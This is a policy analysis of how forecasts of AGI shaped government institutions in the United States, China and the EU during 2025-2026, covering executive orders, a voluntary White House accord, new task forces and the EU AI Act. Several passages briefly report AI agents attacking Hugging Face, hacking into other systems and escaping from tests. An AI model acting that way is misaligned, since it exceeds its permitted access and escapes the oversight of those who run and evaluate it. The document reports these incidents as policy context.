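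*Superintelligence Strategy*, published in March 2025 by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, reaches a similar conclusion from an argument about deterrence. They expect that a country watching a rival approach superintelligence would sabotage the project, first with cyberattacks and, if those failed, perhaps by bombing data centres. A Manhattan Project would be especially easy to notice. Three months later Wang joined Meta to run its superintelligence division. He had argued against a government bid for dominance, not against competition between companies, but a frightened rival might attack a company's data centre too.

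Supporters of a race can reply that restraint works only if both sides can check it, and inspectors would find it much harder to tell what a large data centre is training than to count missile silos. They can add that if China would race regardless, American restraint would let it win. These are good reasons not to trust China without inspections, but a race would still be unsafe.

### What the Genesis Mission took up

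A year later, on 24 November 2025, Trump made the same comparison when he signed an order launching the Genesis Mission. Broadband Breakfast's *Trump Signs Order Launching 'Project Genesis' to Accelerate AI Science and Research* (2025) described the mission as an effort on the scale of the Manhattan Project. The order (reproduced in Ballotpedia's *Executive Order*) directs the Energy Department to combine its laboratories' supercomputers and scientific data into one platform, which researchers would use to train AI models and agents for fields such as biotechnology, manufacturing and quantum science. The department had 60 days to list at least 20 scientific problems and 270 days to show that the platform worked on one of them.

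The Genesis Mission adopted the commission's comparison, its sense of rivalry and its reliance on private companies. It left out the goal of AGI, the special contracting powers and the DX rating. The order also left the mission dependent on congressional funding. An official who thought AGI was 50 years away could consistently support the mission, because today's AI already helps scientists.

The comparison may also have come naturally to the Energy Department, whose laboratories at Los Alamos and Oak Ridge began as Manhattan Project sites. The mission did give the department a new task and a structure for carrying it out. The mission is better evidence that the administration thought AI would be useful for science than that it expected AGI.

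### DOGE and the 2025 staff cuts

Some people explain the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the cost-cutting effort that Elon Musk led in early 2025, as preparation for AGI. In their view, Musk's team saw little risk in dismissing federal workers because it thought AI would soon do much of the government's work. Trump had created DOGE on the first day of his second term by renaming the US Digital Service, an existing technology unit, and giving it a new purpose. The federal civilian workforce shrank by about a tenth during 2025.

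Some evidence supports this explanation. In April 2024 Musk predicted AI smarter than the smartest person within about two years. Thomas Shedd, a former Tesla engineer who took over a government technology office, told staff he wanted an "AI-first strategy" that included coding agents. In May 2025 *Wired* reported that a recruiter linked to DOGE was looking for engineers to put AI agents into federal agencies. The recruiter claimed that within a year, agents could free up the work of at least 70,000 full-time employees.

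There is little evidence that expectations of AGI caused the federal job cuts. Trump's order of 11 February 2025 justified them as a way to eliminate "waste, bloat, and insularity" and let agencies hire only one person for every four who left. Agencies began by firing probationary employees, who had less legal protection, and many others accepted several months' pay to leave. Neither method selected people whose work AI could do. DOGE's allies also closed 18F, a team of government software developers, though a manager planning to hand work over to AI would have good reason to keep them.

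Republicans had wanted a smaller federal government for decades before anyone in Washington discussed AGI, and that is enough to explain the cuts. A belief in AI may have made some of Musk's staff less worried about who would do the work afterwards, but nobody has published an internal document showing that this belief determined how many people were dismissed. In November 2025 Scott Kupor, the government's personnel director, told Reuters that DOGE no longer existed as a centralised entity, and eleven months later he joined the Super Intelligence Force.

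### The White House Accord

The administration had begun to treat AI as a security problem before the incidents of summer 2026. On 2 June, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), it directed agencies to protect government systems against attacks that use AI and to work with companies on security. The order presented AI as both a strategic asset and a new means of attack. It came six weeks before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, so that attack can't have prompted it. Anthropic's announcement of its Mythos model in April is a more plausible influence.

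On 29 September Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Musk's SpaceXAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026), an analysis by a US law firm, describes four layers of checks on advanced models:

1. The company monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and after release.
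2. An internal team makes sure this monitoring works and that someone fixes any problems.
3. An outside auditor or evaluator checks it independently.
4. An independent committee of the board oversees everyone involved and receives their reports.

The first layer includes preventing models from hacking into systems or using them in unintended ways. OpenAI's and Anthropic's models had both done this in the preceding months, so the incidents clearly influenced the accord. The outside auditor resembles the embedded evaluators that Dario Amodei had proposed two weeks earlier, although the accord does not guarantee auditors the same access as employees.

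The document is one page long and contains no penalties or deadlines (Stan, 2026, *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*). Microsoft and Amazon attended the meeting but didn't sign. Trump's officials met the six companies on 3 December and added dates. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), each company agreed to form its internal team and hire an auditor by the end of the year. By 31 January 2027, each is supposed to have minimum internal standards and will "aim" to convene its board committee.

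The accord therefore reorganises the companies more than the government, and some of them much more than others. OpenAI already had a safety committee with power to delay a release, and Anthropic had given METR access by October. Arnold & Porter warns that a company that breaks its promises might face a lawsuit for deceptive practices, or action from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) if it misled its shareholders. That gives a listed company such as Meta, Google or Anthropic some reason to be careful. Still, a government that wanted reliable enforcement would have asked Congress for a law. The accord says only that it may "make sense to codify these steps" over time.

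### "Super Intelligence" by order

Trump signed Executive Order 14434, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (White House, 2026), on the same day. It directs executive agencies to replace "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" in their letters, websites, reports and policy documents, and not to acknowledge the old term. Agencies don't have to change existing regulations, contracts or grants. The order defines "Super Intelligence" exactly as federal law already defines AI (full text in Hindustan Times, *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*).

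Business Today's *'AI is like fake news'* sets out that legal definition. It covers any machine-based system that pursues goals set by people and makes predictions, recommendations or decisions that affect a real or virtual environment. A program that recommends films meets the definition, so an American official can correctly call it Super Intelligence, even though a forecaster using the ordinary meaning of the term would say that no superintelligence exists.

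The order presents the new name as a description of what AI can already do. Its first section claims that today's best systems far exceed what the scientists who coined "artificial intelligence" imagined, and that they "increasingly" represent a new era. It does not forecast when AI will reach any particular level. MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace 'AI' With 'Super Intelligence'* reports that Trump himself told the United Nations on 22 September that "artificial" makes the technology "sound fake". Hindustan Times describes the change as an attempt to improve public opinion, at a time when 71% of people in a Quinnipiac University poll wanted stricter limits on AI and 73% would oppose a new data centre in their community.

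Trump also told reporters that people called the technology "bigger than the industrial revolution". Taken literally, this is close to the definition of transformative AI, and it may be the boldest claim about AI that any president has made. But he gave no date or evidence, and he used the claim to defend the use of a word. Of the ways a forecast can affect an institution, this is closest to justification, though the order made very few changes that needed justifying.

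Mondaq's *Executive Order Rebrands AI As “Super Intelligence”* concludes that the order changes the government's terminology but not the range of technologies that federal law covers. The order could matter more later, because Trump gave his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, 60 days to propose a legal definition of Super Intelligence and any changes to existing statutes. The deadline passed in late November, but the order did not require Kratsios to publish the proposal, and none appears to have become public by early December. Only Congress can put the proposal into law.

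Trump has since tried to spread the term beyond his own officials. On 8 October he posted that the White House considers anyone who uses the old term "THE ENEMY", but he named no penalty. Hindustan Times' *'Accuracy in language'* reports that on 28 November, annoyed by a Fox News presenter, he wrote that the chairman of the SEC would soon make the new term mandatory. If the SEC did require companies to use it in their filings, the order would begin to affect people outside the government, but for now Trump has only predicted that the SEC will act.

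### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force in a social media post. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it. The other members he named are Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC); Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; and Kupor. Carter (2026), in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*, also lists Vance and the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. The group reports to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026).

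Trump gave the Force the very broad job of managing federal contacts over AI with the companies that build it, the operators of essential services such as power grids, religious bodies, campaign groups and ordinary consumers. It has no statutory authority or budget, as Stan points out, so it can't compel a company to do anything. Its members have powers only through their own agencies. Ferguson's FTC, for example, is investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and METR, which Anthropic relies on as an outside evaluator, over AI agents that escaped from tests. Ferguson therefore has to cooperate with all three while investigating them.

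The membership gives some idea of what Trump wanted. Including an intelligence chief and a Pentagon official suggests concern about security and China, and including an FTC chairman suggests concern about consumers. Reaching out to religious groups makes more sense as politics than as preparation for AGI, especially a month before an election. None of the four people Trump named in his post is an AI researcher. Reporting to the president's chief of staff can still be valuable, because she can settle disputes between departments quickly.

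The Force has 120 days to analyse the risks and opportunities of AI, according to *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar* (DiMolfetta, 2026). If the period began with Trump's announcement, its report is due around 1 February 2027. No report had appeared by early December, but some of the Force's members had helped to set the accord's new deadlines, so the group was at least meeting companies.

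### The Justice Department and the Pentagon

The Justice Department announced a Super Intelligence Task Force on 5 November, based on an internal memorandum of 13 October. Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) reports that Stanley Woodward and Stephen Weiss lead it. Attorney General Todd Blanche wants the task force to work with Clayton's Force and to keep AI from "bad actors at home or abroad".

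Part of this task force already existed. In December 2025, Trump's order *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) gave the attorney general 30 days to set up a group to challenge state AI laws that conflicted with his policy. Pam Bondi, then the attorney general, announced the group on 9 January 2026. Under the October memorandum, the new task force is to incorporate the group's work.

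But the new task force has a much wider mandate. According to National Law Review, it organises the department's criminal and civil cases involving AI, keeps offices from duplicating or obstructing each other's investigations, and recommends which offences to pursue. It also writes guidance for prosecutors, advises on legislation and is the department's main contact with the Force. The FBI and the department's National Security Division have representatives on it.

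Prosecutors are supposed to notify the task force, when it asks, before they open an investigation, bring charges or settle a case that involves AI. National Law Review finds no separate approval requirement but expects the extra step to slow investigations. It would also give a company's lawyers another office to appeal to. This changes how officials work, although the task force can enforce only existing laws.

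The Pentagon's change was much closer to a pure renaming. On 13 November its Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, which dates from December 2021, became the Super Intelligence Office. The Vanguard USA (2026) reports that the office got a new logo and web address, while its programmes, requests to industry and partnerships continued "uninterrupted". Cameron Stanley, who leads the Pentagon's work on AI, called the new name "a clear signal" of the department's direction. In October the Marine Corps had already told its personnel to use the new term, and said the rules on security, privacy, purchasing and responsible use would stay the same.

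| Change | People and duties | Money | Legal power |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI, June 2025 | New mandate inside NIST | None announced | None added |
| White House Accord | New teams, auditors and board committees at the companies | None | Voluntary |
| Executive Order 14434 | New wording in official documents | None | Statutory definition unchanged |
| Super Intelligence Force | Senior officials get a shared task and a line to the White House | No budget | None of its own |
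| Justice Department task force | New coordinators, wider mandate, notice of some cases | None announced | None added |
| Pentagon office | Same programmes under a new name | None announced | None added |

### Incidents, China and the election

The summer's security incidents best explain the content of the accord. A few weeks after the public learned that models had gotten into other people's computers, companies promised to stop their models from doing so. The incidents explain the new name for AI much less well. A government would have more reason to choose a flattering name if it were worried about voters' hostility to AI than if it were worried about AI's dangers.

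Trump had good reason to worry about voters. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) cites an exit poll in which 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their choice for Congress. Trump signed the order and the accord 35 days before the midterm elections and named the Force a month before them. The accord let him show he was doing something about AI without supporting regulation, which he thought would hold the industry back.

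Rivalry with China is a theme in almost all of these documents. Trump told the Force to make sure that America "continues to lead the World", and the Justice Department's memorandum is partly about foreign states misusing American AI. The rivalry helps explain why Trump chose voluntary promises, since he feared that strict rules would slow American companies. It doesn't explain why so much happened in one autumn, because every recent administration has wanted to stay ahead of China.

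American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. After Trump met Xi Jinping in September 2026, Washington announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a regular "Super Intelligence Dialogue", Axios reported. In a statement a day later, China called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The two governments planned their next exchange by November. Katzke and Futerman would consider the channel a small step towards the trust that a joint slowdown needs, though a government that cared only about winning a race would have little use for it.

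Forecasts of AGI had the weakest traceable influence. None of the main orders or memoranda from that autumn gives a date for AGI, and Trump didn't claim that recent evidence had changed his expectations. If he had expected transformative AI within a few years, he might have given the Force a budget and asked Congress for powers. But a president could expect AGI next year and still leave it to the companies because he thought officials would only get in the way. Forecasts may also have had an indirect effect through Amodei and others who had warned the public about what was coming.

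### What the new Congress may alter

Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January 2027. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) gives them at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. The majorities let them investigate the accord, call witnesses and decide which bills reach a vote. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so they will need at least four Republican votes. Overriding a Trump veto takes two-thirds of each house, and they are up to 31 votes short of that in the House and 11 short in the Senate.

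Rules for advanced models have the best chance of attracting enough Republican support to pass. Crowell & Moring reports that members of both parties support bills that would require developers to follow a risk management framework, and that Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced one in June 2026. Such a law could make parts of the accord legally binding. It could also give CAISI the legal basis that its predecessor never had, which would make it harder for a later administration to change CAISI's mandate.

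In September Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a ban on superintelligence and a new Department of Artificial Intelligence, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). A new department would be a far bigger reorganisation than anything Trump did in the autumn, and he would almost certainly veto it. The ban would also need a careful definition of superintelligence. The definition in Trump's order is too broad for this purpose, because it would also outlaw software that recommends films.

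Congress may struggle to reorganise even its own committees. Hakeem Jeffries, who is likely to become speaker of the House, has not ruled out a special committee on AI, but Lau and colleagues cite a report that some incoming committee leaders are lobbying against one to protect their jurisdiction. In the Senate, Chris Van Hollen supported a joint committee on AI, then lost the contest for Democratic leader to Chuck Schumer, who hasn't given his view. The existing committees can still summon Clayton, whose report is due about four weeks after the Democrats take control of them.

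## China and the European Union: how far near-term forecasts shaped their institutions

Leaders in Beijing and Brussels have heard much the same forecasts of AGI as leaders in Washington and London. Qian reports in *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement* that Zheng Nanning, a professor with his own theory of AGI, briefed China's Politburo in April 2025 at a session chaired by Xi Jinping. Weeks later, Ursula von der Leyen forecast that AI would approach human reasoning in 2026. But both governments responded differently from Sunak and Trump. China has set targets for using AI throughout its economy, while the EU has passed a binding law and postponed part of it.

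### "AI Plus"

In August 2025 China's central government, the State Council (2025), told every ministry and province to spread AI through six fields: science, industry, consumption, public welfare, governance and international cooperation. It called the initiative "AI Plus" and set three deadlines:

- By 2027, new smart devices and AI agents should have a "penetration rate" above 70%.
- By 2030, the rate should be above 90%, and AI should be a major source of economic growth.
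- By 2035, China should have a fully "intelligent" economy and society.

The State Council's document doesn't define the penetration rate, so officials could perhaps meet the target by counting everyone whose phone has a built-in assistant. The document doesn't mention AGI, and its later dates come from China's political calendar. A five-year plan ends in 2030, and 2035 is the Communist Party's target date for basically achieving "socialist modernization".

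China's "AI Plus" policy gave existing bodies new duties without creating a new ministry. The National Development and Reform Commission, the country's economic planning agency, coordinates the work, and local governments adapt it to their own conditions. A later manufacturing plan, translated by the US research centre CSET, calls for factories to make deep use of three to five general-purpose models. The State Council also encouraged companies to build AI into their organisational structures, as Meta tried to do in 2026. But it wanted AI agents to do jobs that were dangerous or hard to fill, and told officials to favour innovation that created employment.

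### One phrase in the five-year plan

In March 2026, China's legislature passed its 15th five-year plan, which runs to 2030. In DigiChina's *Forum* (2026), the economist Martin Chorzempa counted 52 mentions of AI, compared with six in the previous plan. The new plan mentions AGI in only one phrase, which commits China to "explore" ways of developing it. Trivium China's *What China’s 15th Five-Year Plan says about AGI, chips, and self-reliance* calls this the first explicit reference to AGI in a major national policy document. It suggests that Beijing chose the cautious verb because it doubted that larger versions of current systems were the only route to AGI, or because it didn't want to base its strategy on a disputed concept.

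Specialists also disagree about whether the phrase means AGI. The Chinese term, *tongyong rengong zhineng*, can also mean "general-purpose AI", a tool with many uses. Johanna Costigan prefers that translation in the DigiChina collection. Qian replies that the plan deals with general-purpose models separately in the next sentence, so the term must now mean something more ambitious. An English report by Xinhua, the state news agency, *China to advance smart economy, promote digital, intelligent development* (2026), uses "artificial general intelligence". This supports Qian's reading, though a news agency's translator doesn't set policy.

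Costigan's stronger argument doesn't depend on the translation. The government's 2026 work report, which covers a single year, doesn't mention AGI. If AGI belongs in the five-year plan but not in the one-year report, Beijing probably regards it as a long-term research goal.

### The dispute over a race

The Wire China's *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence — but U.S. companies are* (2025) argues that China's strategy prioritises long-term development over a race to AGI, and that American companies exaggerate the race in order to win favours from Washington, such as weaker state regulation and access to copyrighted data. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* finds that most Chinese developers compete over efficiency, adoption and robotics, although the heads of DeepSeek and Alibaba do talk about AGI. Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, has said that China concentrates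 on practical problems while Americans pursue AGI to answer philosophical questions.

Qian calls Beijing "AGI-curious, not AGI-pilled" but thinks outsiders have underestimated China's laboratories. Zhang Peng, the head of the AI company Z.ai, has described how a machine might improve itself by acting in the physical world:

1. A model takes in language, images and other information about its surroundings.
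2. It predicts what will happen if it acts in a certain way.
3. It uses a robot's body to act.
4. It compares the result with its prediction, learns from the difference and tries again.

The state-backed Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and several leading scientists hold similar views. Zhang was about to sell shares in his company, so he had the same reason as his American rivals to make grand claims. Scientists without shares to sell are more credible, though they may also have a financial motive if they want grants.

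Local governments have paid for training camps where hundreds of robots practise ordinary tasks, partly under human control. The camps produce the data that step 4 requires, but they would be just as useful to a country that wanted robots to make up for a shrinking workforce. Qian thinks this is probably the government's motive.

Some Chinese laboratories also do work that an American company would call recursive self-improvement. The state-backed Shanghai Innovation Institute reported in September 2025 that it fed records of its agents' work back into their training, and that its system had discovered more than 100 new neural network designs in two days. In February 2026 the company MiniMax claimed that AI was writing 80% of its new code. Neither described its work as recursive self-improvement, and the institute linked its research to the government's "AI Plus" targets.

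In the American cases, organizations used AGI forecasts to justify their decisions. Google's leaders, for example, cited AGI when they merged two laboratories for mainly commercial reasons. According to Qian, some Chinese researchers do the reverse and cite manufacturing or public services to defend research that they hope will lead to AGI. If so, the absence of AGI from official documents is weak evidence about what the laboratories are doing, because researchers who need state money have good reason to copy the state's language.

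The two sides are partly describing different groups. Qian's evidence is strongest on scientists and companies, while the published plans show a government mainly interested in adoption. Whether this emphasis has worked is less clear. CSIS's *Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race* cites a July 2024 survey which found that 83% of Chinese organisations used generative AI, compared with 65% of American ones, but notes that other surveys contradict it.

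How Beijing allocates chips would be a better test of its aims than the words it uses. A government racing to AGI would probably give its best chips to one or two laboratories, while a government that wanted wide adoption would spread them around. The five-year plan combines elements of both approaches, aiming to make computing cheaper for small firms but also to explore building "ultra-large" clusters, which could train very powerful models. It also tightens central control over local governments, which had rushed to build data centres without always checking for demand.

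### An American forecast with effects in China

American expectations of AGI changed Chinese policy, whether or not Chinese officials shared them. The Wire China reports that the Biden administration restricted sales of advanced chips to China partly because it wanted to reach AGI first. Several DigiChina contributors connect these restrictions to the new plan's emphasis on using scarce chips efficiently and replacing foreign technology. The plan promises "extraordinary measures" to make China less dependent on other countries. The finance ministry has also proposed evaluating domestic bids for government contracts as if they were 20% lower, so that a Chinese supplier asking 120 million yuan would beat a foreign one asking 100 million.

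This is a form of fear of a rival in which Beijing had to respond to Washington's actions, whatever it thought of the reasons for them. But American policy didn't create China's wish for independence. ChinaTalk's *An anon asks the question* points out that China launched large state funds for semiconductors in 2014, long before AGI became a common topic in Washington.

### What China's new bodies can do

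China's nearest equivalent to the British institute is the China AI Safety and Development Association, launched in February 2025. Countries with safety institutes had formed an international network without China. DigiChina's *What do we know about China’s new AI safety institute?* (2025) presents the association as a way for China to join international discussions just before the Paris summit. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) found that its main function was to represent China abroad. Diplomacy explains the association's creation much better than a forecast does. Its members include leading experts, but they face obstacles to gaining the influence they want, according to AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* In June 2026 China was also hurrying to establish a World AI Cooperation Organization, according to Xinhua's *China accelerates establishment of World AI Cooperation Organization*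 (2026).

The Chinese government paid attention to the alarm in the American AI industry that September. Foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that countries needed to strengthen safeguards promptly to stop AI "getting out of control", and that the United Nations should take the main role, according to PTI's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings Over Risks* (2026). Chinese authorities had published a new version of their AI safety framework the day before. China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026) reports that the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, called for a comprehensive system to control AI risks.

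In October the Communist Party's leadership and the State Council issued guidelines for systems to monitor AI, warn of risks and respond to emergencies. VOA's *US and China take different paths on super intelligence regulation* explains that the guidelines lack detailed rules because agencies still have to write the standards and decide how to enforce them. The State Council had already asked for these three kinds of system in "AI Plus" a year earlier, but the summer's attacks by AI agents may have made the request more urgent.

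China's regulators already have more power over AI companies than CAISI or the British institute. They can require a security assessment, make a company register its algorithms and order it to correct faults. They use these powers for censorship as well as safety, and the Party would want to control chatbot output even if it thought AGI was impossible.

China's clearest institutional change of the autumn was the opening of the China National Data Group, the 100th state-owned company that the central government runs directly. It develops data resources and helps industries share them. Vice-Premier Ding Xuexiang said it would help China seize opportunities in AI, according to *China establishes National Data Group in Xiong'an* in the state newspaper Global Times. Good training data is already scarce, which justifies the company even without a forecast of imminent transformative AI.

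### How general-purpose models entered the EU's AI Act

The European Commission, which drafts EU laws, proposed the AI Act in April 2021, 19 months before ChatGPT's release. The draft mainly regulated how people used AI. A company that used software to screen job applicants or assess borrowers would have strict duties, while one that used it to recommend films would have hardly any. This scheme didn't fit a model that could do all three.

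National governments had started discussing general-purpose AI before ChatGPT came out, but its success made the lack of specific rules for such models hard to ignore. In June 2023 the European Parliament voted to impose specific duties on their developers. France, Germany and Italy objected in November and proposed codes of conduct instead, partly to protect young European developers such as France's Mistral. Negotiators reached a compromise in December.

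Under the EU's AI Act, developers of general-purpose models must document how they built them and have a policy for respecting copyright. If a model poses a "systemic risk", its developer must also test it, reduce the dangers, report serious incidents and protect it from theft. The Act presumes such a risk when training takes more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of the threshold in Biden's executive order. Neither threshold depends on a forecast of when transformative AI will arrive.

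Fear of extreme risks had reached the EU's leaders by September 2023, when von der Leyen quoted a public warning by AI researchers and executives about the risk of human extinction. But Parliament had voted on the AI Act three months earlier, and the release of ChatGPT explains the timing better than a forecast does, as it does for Britain's first taskforce.

### The AI Office

The Commission created the EU AI Office in January 2024 to enforce the new rules. National regulators would supervise most uses of AI, but it made little sense for 27 countries to investigate the same few models separately. The Commission put the office inside its existing digital department rather than making it an independent agency.

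Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover, or €15 million if that is higher. It can also demand documents, run its own evaluations of a model and, in serious cases, order a developer to withdraw the model from the European market. The British institute can do none of this without the company's consent.

Yet Britain gave its institute much more money at the start, about €113 million compared with €46 million for the AI Office, according to Negele and colleagues. The AI Office also has stricter rules on pay and hiring, which make it harder to recruit engineers, and it can't work on defence or national security because EU countries keep those powers. The EU therefore gave its office strong legal powers but limited means to investigate the companies it regulates.

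### The Omnibus

In 2026 the EU postponed many of the duties in the original proposal. The law postponing them, known as the Omnibus, took effect on 27 July (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026), six days before most of the duties for high-risk uses would have begun.

| Rules | Original start | Start under the Omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| Duties of general-purpose model developers | August 2025 | Unchanged |
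| The Commission's power to fine those developers | August 2026 | Unchanged |
| High-risk uses, such as hiring and credit | August 2026 | December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | August 2027 | August 2028 |

The delay seems odd given von der Leyen's forecast. If AI approached human reasoning in 2026, employers could use it to reject job applicants for more than a year before the high-risk rules applied. The main reasons the Commission gave for the delay were practical and did not depend on any view about AGI. The technical standards that companies needed were late, and the Commission wanted to reduce the burden on business.

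The EU didn't weaken its rules for the most advanced models, however. It gave employers more time to comply but kept its power to fine the developers of the largest models. An official worried mainly about AGI might well have made the same choice, but that power was already in the 2024 Act, so keeping it shows only that lawmakers didn't want to remove it. The Omnibus was mostly about ordinary businesses, though it also banned AI-generated intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material from December 2026.

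### A call for an AGI report

In a 2025 report for RAND Europe and the Centre for Future Generations, a non-profit research group, Negele and colleagues give a range of 2030 to 2040, or possibly earlier, for the arrival of AGI. They base this on finding no sign that computing power, data or better algorithms will run short sharply enough to rule out that timeline. They don't present the range as a precise forecast, but they conclude that Europe is not ready.

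They found that European governments differed greatly in their ability to follow advanced AI. Britain had at least 300 people working on AI policy and judging where the technology was heading, according to a government source. France had brought existing bodies together as the National Institute for the Evaluation and Security of AI. Critics feared that its member bodies would compete with each other and that its budget was less secure than the British institute's. Germany had AI units in many ministries but no such institute, and didn't take part in the international network.

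These measures of staff and organisation don't directly show what ministers believe. A government might have few experts because it doubts that AGI is near, or because it can't match American salaries. Negele and colleagues also suggest that Britain's expertise helped it to host the first AI summit, but Sunak had announced the summit months before the institute opened, so ministers' ambition may have produced both the expertise and the summit.

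Negele and colleagues ask the Commission's president to order an "AGI Preparedness Report" within months. They want a senior political figure to lead it, and they take Mario Draghi's 2024 report on European competitiveness as their model. The report would examine how Europe could benefit from AGI without depending on foreigners, prepare society for sudden change, and help keep the world stable. Negele and colleagues prefer a report to immediate action because Europe could lose a great deal either by investing too early or by failing to secure access to the best models. This is a sensible way to handle uncertainty, though it would use some of the little time they think Europe has.

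The Commission had already written in its *AI Continent Action Plan* of April 2025 that the next generation of models might be a leap towards AGI. France, Germany and the Commission had also announced a Frontier AI Initiative, but Negele and colleagues found its practical steps uncertain. Much of the EU's other AI spending was spread over several departments and 27 countries, with limited coordination.

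### Why they differed from Washington and London

Disbelief doesn't seem to have held back the EU's main institutions. Von der Leyen publicly named an early date, while the British government named none and put more money into its institute. If belief determined spending, the Commission would have had the larger budget. Her remark may have been a speechwriter's rhetoric, however, and many national officials may disagree with her.

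Disbelief could explain more in China, where prominent people openly doubt that the technology will do what Americans expect. ChinaTechNews' *Chinese Policy Analyst Attacks America's New 'Super Intelligence'* (2026) describes an article in which the scholar Jiang Yuhao argued that AI's productivity gains remain concentrated among software developers and data-centre operators. Jiang doesn't speak for the Politburo, but even the Chinese scientists who expect AGI tend to think machines must first learn from the physical world, which takes longer than writing code.

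China's other priorities are easier to document. Its birth rate is low, American restrictions limit its supply of chips, and its officials must meet growth targets. Each of these gives the government a reason to spread existing AI through factories and public services. Europe has had to deal with Russia's war in Ukraine, weak growth and a worsening relationship with the United States. These problems explain why AGI was not at the top of the agenda, but they also give Europe a reason to want its own AI, so they can't explain the EU's choices by themselves.

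Legal procedure best explains the form of the EU's response. The EU has strong powers to regulate products sold in its single market but very little power over national security. It therefore added advanced models to a product law already before the European Parliament, whereas Sunak could create a research team on his own authority. The EU's approach was slower than Britain's, but it produced duties that a new leader can't cancel with a signature, the way Trump cancelled Biden's order. Procedure explains less in China, where the leadership can change policy quickly. Angela Huyue Zhang, a law professor, argues in DigiChina's collection that Chinese regulators often choose to let a new technology develop and intervene once a danger becomes visible.

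The lack of leading developers also matters in Europe. European models were six to twelve months behind the best American and Chinese ones in late 2025, and Europe had about 5% of the world's AI computing power, compared with roughly 75% in the United States. Officials in Brussels therefore depend on foreign companies for information, and few powerful local firms ask them for help in a race to AGI. But Britain was in a similar position and built its institute anyway, so the lack of leading developers can't explain why the EU and Britain chose differently. China has plenty of capable developers, but Costigan argues that the state sets their priorities, whereas American officials mostly react to the laboratories' predictions.

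China's secrecy prevents a firmer conclusion about its motives. Nobody outside the leadership has a full record of what the Politburo discussed after Zheng's briefing, and no court case has released private emails, as Musk's lawsuit did for OpenAI. The public plans are also meant to direct local officials and reassure foreigners. If Beijing had decided to pursue AGI quietly, it could have published the same targets for smart devices and factories while giving a few laboratories the chips and money they needed.
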